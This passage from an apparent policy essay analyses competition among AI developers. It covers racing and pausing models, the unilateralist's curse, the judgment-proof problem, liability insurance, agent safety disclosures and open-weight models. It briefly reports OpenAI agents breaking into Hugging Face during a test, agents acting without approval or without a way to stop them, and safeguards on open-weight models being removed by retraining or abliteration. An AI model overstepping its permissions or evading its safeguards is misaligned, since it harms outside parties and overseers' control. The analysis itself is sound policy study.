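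More recent changes are harder to attribute to growth. Southwest ended free checked bags for most passengers in May 2025. The previous September, it had estimated that bag fees would bring in $1.5 billion a year but cost it $1.8 billion in lost business (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 it dropped the open seating that had distinguished it for more than half a century (Yamat, 2026, *50-year tradition of Southwest Airlines*). McGrath, in *Beware the business school case study*, sees these changes as a victory for the activist investors at Elliott Management. If she is right, a maverick can also stop breaking with its rivals because its shareholders want something different.

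In April 2026 Southwest raised its bag fees at about the same time as Delta, United and JetBlue. Fortune (2026) links the increases to the war in the Middle East, which had pushed up fuel costs for all four airlines, so the similar timing need not mean they coordinated.

### From fares to autonomy

For AI developers, the equivalent of a low fare is an agent that does more before a person approves its work. Unit cost becomes what the extra autonomy costs the developer in lawsuits, security work, lost business customers and damage to its reputation. A startup may pay more than Google for computing power and still have the lower cost in this sense, because it has less to lose and a court can't collect more than the startup owns. The model leaves some room for this broader meaning of cost. Kwoka and colleagues write that the entrant's lower cost can stand for any advantage that earns it more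 at the same price, such as better quality or service.

For an AI developer, capacity means the number of customers it can serve, which depends on its computing power, its staff and how many people trust a newcomer with their accounts. This limit is weak for agents that people run on their own machines. Such an agent could reach a huge number of users before its developer has much revenue, so the developer might cause a lot of disruption without gaining anything that would make it cautious.

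Profit is harder to apply to AI, because many AI startups lose money and hope to become valuable later. For them, the relevant figure is the company's expected value, including the chance that a daring product lets it overtake the leaders. A startup that will probably fail unless it stands out has little reason to value the long-term benefits of cooperation. This resembles the high discount rate on Baker's list of maverick traits.

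The analogy fails in at least two places. In the model, the entrant's extra output lowers the price for the whole market, whatever the incumbent wants, but AI has no market-wide level of autonomy. If a startup releases an agent that never asks for permission, Anthropic's agents will keep asking until Anthropic decides to change that.

Developers also don't pool their profits, so a startup that holds back gets no share of what the incumbents earn. It may gain from fewer accidents and less public hostility, but it would get most of those benefits even if the incumbents alone held back. So the model's main reason for changing sides is weak in AI.

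A better reason to expect a successful AI maverick to become cautious is that its cost advantage would shrink as it grew. The model treats the entrant's size and cost advantage as separate, but an AI startup that wins large business customers gains revenue and a reputation, which make an accident more expensive. It might therefore become cautious even if it ignored its rivals.

### Testing the prediction

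The prediction is that AI mavericks grow more cautious as they succeed. Their caution has to be measured relative to their rivals', because agents across the industry do more on their own each year. For each release, one could record which actions the agent takes without approval by default, what permissions it requests, and how long its developer tested it. This would support the prediction if the developers that began as the least restrained moved towards the middle of the industry as their revenue grew, and no accident or new law explained the change.

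A comparison like the one between Southwest's routes would be stronger. Suppose a developer leads the market in coding agents but has few customers for its personal assistant. The prediction is that it will take more chances with the assistant than with the coding agents, relative to its rivals in each market. The same managers would run both products and much the same law would apply to them, but a fair test would have to allow for their different risks.

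If several developers reached the size of today's incumbents and were still the least restrained, that would count heavily against the prediction. OpenAI was already an incumbent when it presented a more independent assistant in September 2026, so a large company can still be bold. But a single launch doesn't show whether OpenAI had become more or less cautious than its rivals over time. Evidence that the boldest large developers also had the best technology would favour Zhao's account.

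How a newly cautious developer responded when its rivals loosened their restrictions would also help explain its caution. It should loosen its own soon afterwards if it had been coordinating with them, but would have less reason to follow if it was mainly worried about lawsuits and its reputation. If its caution began when new investors took control, that caution might have had little to do with growth, as at Southwest.

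Even if the prediction is right, the change may come too late to preserve restraint. Southwest undercut other airlines for decades before it began to behave more like them, and in Kwoka and colleagues' model the entrant disrupts the market most just before it starts to cooperate.

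## How one unwilling developer changes what the others do

A developer that won't hold back can defeat everyone else's restraint in two ways. It can cause the harm the others are trying to prevent, for example by releasing an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, and then their care hardly matters. Or it can release something harmless but popular and take customers until its rivals decide they must abandon restraint to compete. A developer may be capable of only one of these, because the first requires dangerous technology and the second requires a competitive product.

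### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose several developers could each release an agent that spends money and installs software without asking. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this for certain. Each developer makes its own estimate of the net benefit and releases the agent if the estimate is positive, so one mistaken estimate is enough to put the agent on the market.

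*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging the release worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1, that is 0.41 for 5 developers and 0.995 for 50.

Every developer in this model wants what is best for everyone, and none is reckless. Their estimates are right on average. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but the outcome depends on its highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm.

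The figure of 0.995 is too high if AI developers' errors are correlated, and they probably are. Developers use similar methods, run similar tests and read each other's research, so they are likely to overlook the same dangers. If all 50 always reached the same verdict, the probability would stay at 0.1. The real probability is presumably between 0.1 and 0.995, though each developer's p may be well above 0.1 when it stands to make money from the release.

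The formula also assumes that the release is harmful. If the release is beneficial, having many developers who could go ahead helps, because one bold developer makes up for the others' excessive caution. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this argument, citing the original paper's concession that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

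A developer that understands the curse can correct for it by asking what it would believe if it knew its estimate was the highest. In the paper's worked example, which measures estimates in standard deviations of the developers' errors, a developer should go ahead on any estimate above zero if it is the only one that could act. If two developers could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. But a developer that mainly wants the sales, rather than to avoid the harm, has no reason to make this correction.

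Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. But the same arithmetic applies to joining such an agreement. If a pause starts only when all five developers sign, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41% chance of never starting.

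### How lost business ends restraint

When a developer takes customers instead of causing harm, the outcome depends on how its rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh model this in their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold, but above it there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means keeping the frontier level with the threshold.

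When a firm races, its progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. If both pace, each firm's profit grows more slowly, at g(α − β), but without the hazard of racing.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, that they discount future profits at a rate r, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Then, per dollar of current profit:

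- racing together is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)
- pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth both firms get from racing, so they prefer to pace when the hazard is at least that large. If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

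If g is 0.6 and α − β is 0.1 a year, the cutoff is 0.04. A developer that estimates the hazard at 0.03 prefers that both race, and one that estimates it at 0.06 prefers that both pace. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 11.1 times current annual profit to both developers, while racing is worth 12.5 times to the optimist and 9.1 times to the pessimist. These figures are invented, and the paper does not model this disagreement, since its two firms are alike and share one hazard.

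The pessimist can't easily win the optimist over by offering to slow down. A firm that races from a level start sets the frontier itself, so its rival can't add to the hazard, and the rival can't go any faster either. The racing firm therefore gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, and the optimist thinks joint racing is worth more than pacing.

The pessimist now faces a rival that will race regardless. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard in this model, so if the pessimist slows down, the optimist takes the lead, the world is no safer, and the pessimist loses profit. The pessimist therefore races too, although it still thinks the hazard is 0.06.

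A cautious developer that starts with a lead has more choice, because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. But the rival keeps advancing while the leader waits, so the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than it would give up if both slowed down. This creates a second cutoff and divides the possibilities into three regions. The table uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

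| Effective hazard | In the illustration | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.04 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.04 to 0.08 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.08 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

Between the cutoffs, a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In an example with different parameters, Fudenberg and Koh place the leader at the safety threshold and the other firm slightly behind. The leader waits if it expects the follower to pace after catching up. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races before anyone has overtaken it.

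That difference is only about 1.5%, and a modest fear of lawsuits could reverse the decision. The firms in the model care about disaster only because it ends their own profits. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses.

The example also means that a follower developing at full speed isn't necessarily breaking restraint, because even in the pacing equilibrium the firm behind races until it catches up. It threatens restraint if the others expect it to keep racing after that.

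Faster safety research can change an unwilling developer's mind. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the illustration, the cutoff falls from 0.04 to 0.02, and the developer that estimates the hazard at 0.03 now prefers pacing.

The model probably understates the danger when developers compete on autonomy, because it assumes that risk depends only on the frontier and that a second racing firm adds none. Accidents with agents also depend on how many agents are running and what their users let them do. If a startup's popular agent leads Google and OpenAI to drop their approval steps, the risk could rise a great deal even if the startup's agent remains the most autonomous.

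### Secrecy and suspicion

If the hazard is between the cutoffs, two firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race when the other does. The threat is weaker when capabilities are hidden. If a new model stays inside the company for a time L before release, a firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest detection lag at which firms can sustain pacing. With the same illustrative figures, that limit is about seven years if the hazard is 0.06, but only about 1.4 years if it is 0.045. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.04 and can be sustained at any lag if it is 0.08 or above. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would effectively shorten the lag. The lag matters less for product permissions, which rivals can easily see.

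Restraint can also fail when every developer is willing to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms, each of which might be a type that never stops. Stopping is permanent, and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the other is too unlikely to be willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

They need much less trust when the danger is greater. With the parameters the paper uses for its charts and an average detection delay of two units of time, its formulas give a minimum of about a 9% chance that the rival is willing to stop. This is low because the hazard is 1 per unit of time, which makes racing close to suicidal. If the hazard is 0.6, with everything else unchanged, the minimum rises to about 38%, so suspicion does more damage when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

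Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. If firms learn of each other's actions sooner, a firm that stops first gets a response from its rival sooner, but a firm also loses less by racing until its rival has stopped. At some levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring makes stopping together impossible, and only much faster monitoring makes it possible again.

Fudenberg and Koh also describe a "nothing left to lose" effect. If the danger from a technology remains after firms stop developing it, greater background danger makes them race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. A developer that made the world permanently more dangerous could therefore weaken its rivals' reasons for restraint, even if it took no customers from them.

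An earlier model reached a different conclusion about secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can use information to catch a cheat and respond. The model is therefore a poor guide to developers who watch each other for years, though it may fit a final sprint.

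### When a developer is too small or too far behind to matter

In the same model, if the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can ignore a rival when its lead is at least as large as the teams' enmity. Enmity measures how much a team minds another team winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When the lead is smaller, the leader's safety level equals the lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it chooses a safety level of 1, meaning it takes every precaution, as it would without a rival.

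In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that in a race without a finish line, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. They also list five conditions that favour cooperation, one of which is that a developer loses little if it cooperates and others don't. A large lead partly limits that loss.

But a rival that doesn't change the leader's behaviour can still be dangerous. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence. When the countries are nearly level, both race unless they consider a loss of control very harmful. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other continues, which the paper calls Subversion. The laggard may then cause the catastrophe that the leader paused to avoid.

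A lead is also temporary. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a follower would need to catch a leader that stopped completely. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source of progress disappears as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

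By this estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay would not have let a rival six months behind catch up, even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped. American rivals are usually closer than that, so Anthropic has more reason to worry about them. But Gan finds that slowing the leader under either of two rules for pacing domestic development lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the worldwide chance if the follower races, because the follower can then catch up when both have very powerful systems.

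In a long pause, a developer too far behind to matter at first can become important later, even if the gap in capability stays the same. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that secretly resumed after both sides had observed a pause for two years would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader, instead of 12. In the paper's main example, the two sides can sustain their agreement for just under 19 months. These figures depend on the scenario, but the problem would arise in any pause that stopped research while the supply of chips kept growing.

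A developer's size matters mainly for its ability to take business from competitors. Incumbents can keep their approval steps when a startup has only a handful of customers, unless the startup can expand quickly or the incumbents' largest customers start asking for the same features.

A developer with any market share can cause the harm itself if its system is capable of doing the damage. The N in the unilateralist's curse therefore excludes projects whose agents can't do anything dangerous, but includes a project with a capable agent and a few hundred users, even if no incumbent has ever lost a sale to it.

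## Startups and other actors that bear little of the harm

If a startup's agent causes a disaster, a court can order the startup to compensate its victims in full, but they can collect only what it owns, which may be very little compared with the damage. A small developer therefore has a reason to allow its agents more autonomy than a rich competitor would, even if both understand the danger equally well.

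### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such parties engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that creates $100,000 of liability than one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

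Suppose a developer would earn $5 million by launching a new agent, with a 1% chance that the agent causes $1 billion in harm to people who never chose to use it. The expected harm is $10 million, so the launch does more harm than good. A firm that could pay for all the harm would expect to pay $10 million, so it would not launch. A startup with $20 million in assets would expect to pay only $0.2 million, so it would. Any firm with less than $500 million in assets would do the same, because 1% of its assets is less than the $5 million it stands to earn, so even quite a large company can be judgment-proof against a particular danger.

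If the developer could add an approval step that costs it $1 million in lost sales but cuts the chance of disaster to 0.2%, expected harm would fall to $2 million and the launch would become worthwhile. The table shows each firm's expected profit if the law makes developers pay for any harm their agents cause.

| Firm's assets | Profit without the step | Profit with the step | What the firm does |
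|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $4.8 million | $3.96 million | Launches without the step |
| $300 million | $2 million | $3.4 million | Launches with the step |
| $1 billion or more | −$5 million | $2 million | Launches with the step |

The startup leaves out the step because it would save only $0.16 million in expected liability. The step pays for itself only when a firm has more than $125 million in assets.

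The legal rule makes some difference, because under a negligence rule a firm pays only if it took too little care. If courts accept the approval step as enough care, a firm that adds it avoids liability altogether, so the step is worth its cost to a firm with at least $100 million, rather than $125 million. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives firms that can't pay in full a stronger reason to be careful. For the startup with $20 million, the step still costs more than it saves.

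Evidence from outside AI supports the theory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect. Economists have also found large companies buying hazardous inputs from small suppliers with few assets. An AI incumbent could similarly leave its riskiest products to a thinly funded partner.

### Which AI developers could pay

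Trout tests which AI developers are judgment-proof by imagining that each suddenly owes $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but startups such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue probably couldn't. Their annualised revenues ranged from under $10 million to about $100 million, and most of their value was in software, brand names and skilled staff, which creditors can't easily sell. OpenAI was harder to classify, because it was losing billions of dollars a year but might have persuaded its investors to cover the bill.

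These finances date from mid-2025, and Trout's description of Anthropic is now out of date. Trout also counted Anthropic among the startups that such a debt might bankrupt, though it was the most likely of them to raise more money.

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't, because the leading developers had too much money for it to explain their behaviour and other pressures seemed stronger. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition about two of the best-funded companies in the industry, so it is weak evidence of how a startup with $20 million would act.

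### Runway, reputation, investors and belief

The simple theory counts only what a firm owns today, but the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this loss. A firm may take more care than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it takes even less care than you would expect from its small assets if the main threat is poor profits.

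Suppose the startup in the example has $20 million and also expects future profits worth $600 million. An accident would cost its owners $620 million, and a 1% risk of that costs them $6.2 million on average, so they decline to launch without the approval step. But if the startup has only a 10% chance of surviving to earn those profits, they are worth just $60 million to the owners now, and the risk of an accident costs them $0.8 million. If the launch would also raise the startup's chance of survival to 15%, the owners would gain another $30 million in expected profits. The approval step would then probably seem dispensable to them, particularly if it would make the product less exciting to investors.

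Trout thinks many AI startups are in this second position. They are spending their investors' money quickly and have to show rapid growth before it runs out. Falling behind a competitor is a more immediate danger to them than a rare disaster.

A new company also has little reputation to lose, and it shares the damage to the industry's reputation with everyone else. A startup that cuts corners keeps the extra sales, while Google and OpenAI would suffer much of any public backlash. Trout compares this to the position of American nuclear plant operators, who concluded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

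Venture capital adds to the pressure because funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few enormous successes to pay for them. A fund that puts $10 million into each of 30 startups can lose at most $10 million on any one, and a single startup that returns $300 million pays for them all. The fund therefore has good reason to prefer long shots. However, if all 30 startups sell AI agents, a disaster at one could reduce the value of the other 29. The fund should then want to restrain its most reckless company, though it may not find out in time which one it is.

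Some founders believe their product is safe. A founder who puts the chance of a $1 billion disaster at 0.01% instead of 1% expects only $100,000 in harm, and would launch without the approval step even if the company could pay for all the damage. Trout notes that technology founders tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and that the developer most willing to build powerful agents quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. This resembles the unilateralist's curse. Experience does little to correct such mistakes when disasters are rare.

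### Whether compulsory insurance would help

A judgment-proof startup has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of coverage, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

The law could require the startup to insure anyway. If the premium equaled the expected harm, full coverage would cost $10 million without the approval step and $2 million with it. The startup would then add the step and launch, just as a firm with $1 billion would. Partial coverage could also work. If the law required assets and insurance totaling $300 million, the startup would make the same choice as the table's firm with $300 million.

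A simpler rule would bar firms without enough assets from selling powerful agents. But this would exclude a startup willing to add the step and pay for the remaining expected harm, and it would give qualifying firms no new reason to be careful. It also wouldn't affect a rich founder who was sure that nothing would go wrong. Insurance can affect such a founder, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the founder's.

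All of this assumes the insurer can check whether the approval step exists. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory coverage can make people less careful. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability and pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose. The effect is larger when the person could have paid for the harm, since the insurer now pays most of it. A minimum-asset rule may be better when insurers can't observe care. An insurer could check fairly easily whether an agent asks before deleting files, but would find it much harder to judge how well a startup had tested or was monitoring the agent.

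The case for insurance and asset requirements also depends on who gets hurt. If the victims are the firm's own customers and they understand the danger, they will pay less for the product or buy another one, so the firm already has some reason to make it safe. Shavell therefore finds that these requirements tend to be undesirable for this kind of harm. The case for them is stronger when an AI agent harms outsiders, for example by breaking into another company's computers.

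Compulsory and voluntary insurance have a mixed record in other industries. Trout reports that insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. Liability insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid blame rather than prevent accidents, as some cyber insurers have done.

Price could be a larger obstacle for AI startups. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage for catastrophic AI risks would cost about 6% to 10% of the amount covered, and that insurers might refuse to offer much more than $500 million. Even at 6%, $300 million of coverage would cost $18 million. The startup in the example would have to abandon its launch, even the version with the approval step, which does more good than harm. The public would be safer but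 would lose a useful product because insurers were uncertain about the risk.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of coverage for specified catastrophes, and would bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Requiring every AI company to buy insurance, with limits of around $100 million, would spread insurers' attention over many small policies, most of which would probably exclude catastrophes. The government would encourage the advanced developers to form a jointly owned insurer, which could inspect its members and pay for safety research. If they didn't form one, the government could compel the insurance industry to provide the coverage.

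Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though the company didn't fund the research. The proposal may well be good for the most advanced developers, but it would leave out most of the startups the judgment-proof theory is about. Trout mentions that it could include smaller developers and require more coverage as their business grew. This would make insurance cheaper for them, but a tiny startup with a dangerous agent would still have too little coverage.

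Another of Shavell's remedies may suit startups better. The law can extend liability to someone who has more assets and some control over the firm's conduct. If a startup's agent runs on another company's model, that could be the model's supplier, which would then have a reason to watch how the startup used it. Shavell also discusses direct safety rules and criminal penalties. Criminal penalties can deter someone with no money, but he notes that they are costly to impose.

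### What the AI Agent Index recorded

If the theory is right, developers with less to lose should take fewer precautions. The most useful public record for checking this is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 agents available at the end of 2025.

The selection started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break complex goals into steps, act through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Finally, the agent or its developer had to be prominent. An agent met this condition if it had heavy search traffic or was popular on the software site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain industry groups and safety commitments.

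The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including the underlying model, what the agent did without approval, whether users could stop it, and how the developer had tested it. They relied on public information and did not test the agents' behaviour themselves. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

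Only four agents had their own system card, a report in which a developer describes a system's risks and the tests it ran. They were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other agents ran on models from these three companies, which had often published system cards for the models. But those cards don't cover the tools, memory and permissions that another developer adds, which can make a safe model dangerous.

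Staufer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Companies that sell agents to businesses mostly treated safety as a matter of data security and compliance with standards. Many let customers build and configure their own agents, so no single company controlled or could see the whole system. The customer might be unable to inspect the model, and the platform might not know what the agent was used for. Developers were also free to publish nothing, and more of them reported on their agents' capabilities than on their safety.

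### Startups and large developers compared

The Index appears to support the theory. All four system cards came from leading developers. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus, from the startup of the same name, and the agent from China's Moonshot AI tied for last with one field each. Once a user started Comet, a browser agent from the startup Perplexity, it completed tasks without asking for approval, whereas ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no record of outside testing.

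But a developer's wealth doesn't explain the results well. Among agents built for businesses, 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% among chat agents. The business group included products from Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and SAP, which all have plenty to lose. IBM's and Alibaba's agents were also among the four that acted autonomously without any documented way for users to stop them.

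Anthropic fits the theory even less well. In 2025 Trout considered it a startup that might go bankrupt over a $20 billion debt, yet its agent had the most complete safety record of the 30. The four system cards all came from developers that built their own leading models and already had staff who tested them. Having such models and staff seems to predict disclosure better than a company's ability to pay damages does.

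The Index also measures what companies publish, not how careful they are. A large developer has the staff to write long reports about a risky product, while a careful startup with ten employees may never write one. The sample leaves out most of the poorest developers too, because an obscure startup with $20 million would not have met any of the tests of prominence. The Index closed before OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, drew wide attention in 2026.

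A fairer test would compare the same startups' agents before and after large funding rounds. A startup that raises $500 million has much more to lose the next day, even if it has no new customers. If it then adds approval steps, that would support the judgment-proof theory specifically, not just the general idea that firms grow more cautious as they get larger.

### Why incumbents may be the bigger risk-takers

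The largest developers are also judgment-proof if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets could earn $5 billion from a new model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $0.5 billion, so it goes ahead. Its assets would cover 5% of the harm, not much more than the 2% that the startup could cover in the earlier example. If the disaster killed everyone, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

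Governments may also protect incumbents in ways they wouldn't protect startups. They sometimes rescue companies that the economy depends on, and they help disaster victims whether or not the company responsible repays the cost. Trout thinks AI developers are increasingly likely to benefit from this, because American administrations of both parties have come to see the industry as vital to national security and the economy. A disaster might instead turn the public against the industry and lead to harsh regulation, in which case the developer couldn't count on a rescue. A government would have little reason to rescue a startup that sold an error-prone shopping agent.

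Incumbents also have the most dangerous technology. Nearly all the agents in the Index depended on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, so a startup that wanted to build a recklessly powerful agent would usually have to use a model that an incumbent had already decided to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Trout's examples of neglected safety also come from the leading companies, and include reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model.

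The Index lists security incidents or reported concerns for eight agents, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that large developers are less careful, since their products have far more users and attract more security researchers. An unnoticed flaw in a startup's agent wouldn't be counted.

Whether a startup or a large company has worse incentives depends on the size of the disaster. If an agent could do $1 billion in damage, Google would have to pay for all of it and a small startup for almost none, so the startup has much less reason to be careful. If the agent could do $10 trillion in damage, neither could cover it, and the fear of lawsuits would restrain Google only a little more than the startup. Google would still have a valuable business and a reputation to protect, but it would also be much more likely to have a model capable of causing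 that disaster.

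## Developers of open-weight models

When a company uses Claude or GPT, the model stays on computers that its developer controls. The developer can refuse a request, notice that a customer's agent is probing other firms' networks, close the account or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these powers over every copy that someone else runs. If the model is good enough, people can use it to get what incumbents have decided to withhold.

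### What a developer gives up with the weights

Once model weights are published, nobody can take them back. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can release a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and their owners may prefer them.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from open-weight models. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests and runs separate programs on its own servers to scan requests and answers. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out the scanning programs. Suppressing the trained refusals takes more work, but people can do it by retraining the model or by editing its weights, which is called abliteration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body for AI, tests how easily people can misuse a model through prompts alone. For open-weight models, it treats the results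 as a lower bound (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

The developer can't see what people do with their copies either. Amodei gave all these reasons in a July 2026 post for Anthropic, arguing that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse the company of disparaging open-weight models to protect itself from cheaper competition. That possible motive is a good reason to doubt his overall estimate of the risk, but these particular points are true regardless.

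Open weights also lower the price of using a model, because any hosting company can offer it without having paid to train it, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Position* that this cost can still be high. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want a model of this size have to rent it from a host, which can monitor its customers and cut them off. But customers who object can move to a less watchful host or rent computers and run the model themselves.

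### Publishing a model and letting it act

Whoever runs an open-weight model, rather than its developer, decides how much autonomy it gets. A bank might use Moonshot's Kimi to draft emails that an employee approves, while a student might give the same model every permission on a rented server.

The developer of an open-weight model affects how well the model works alone. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company trained K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on hundreds of kinds of task, and the score on an internal test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Moonshot also sells its own agent products, such as Kimi Code, and chooses which actions in them need approval.

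Open-weight models threaten approval steps much sooner than they threaten delays in training. A user who dislikes an approval step can switch today to a somewhat less capable open-weight agent, but no open-weight developer can offer the abilities of a delayed model until it has matched the best existing models and then surpassed them.

### How many months open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

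| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. K3.1 Pro was by then 93 days behind, because a model's lag grows by one day each day after it is finished.

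Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, although DeepSeek's own results suggested two. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. Developers can tune a model for published tests, and the questions can leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The 64-day figure for K3.1 Pro may therefore understate its lag.

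The gap seems narrower in hacking, which matters most for dangerous agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted in Import AI (2026), found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

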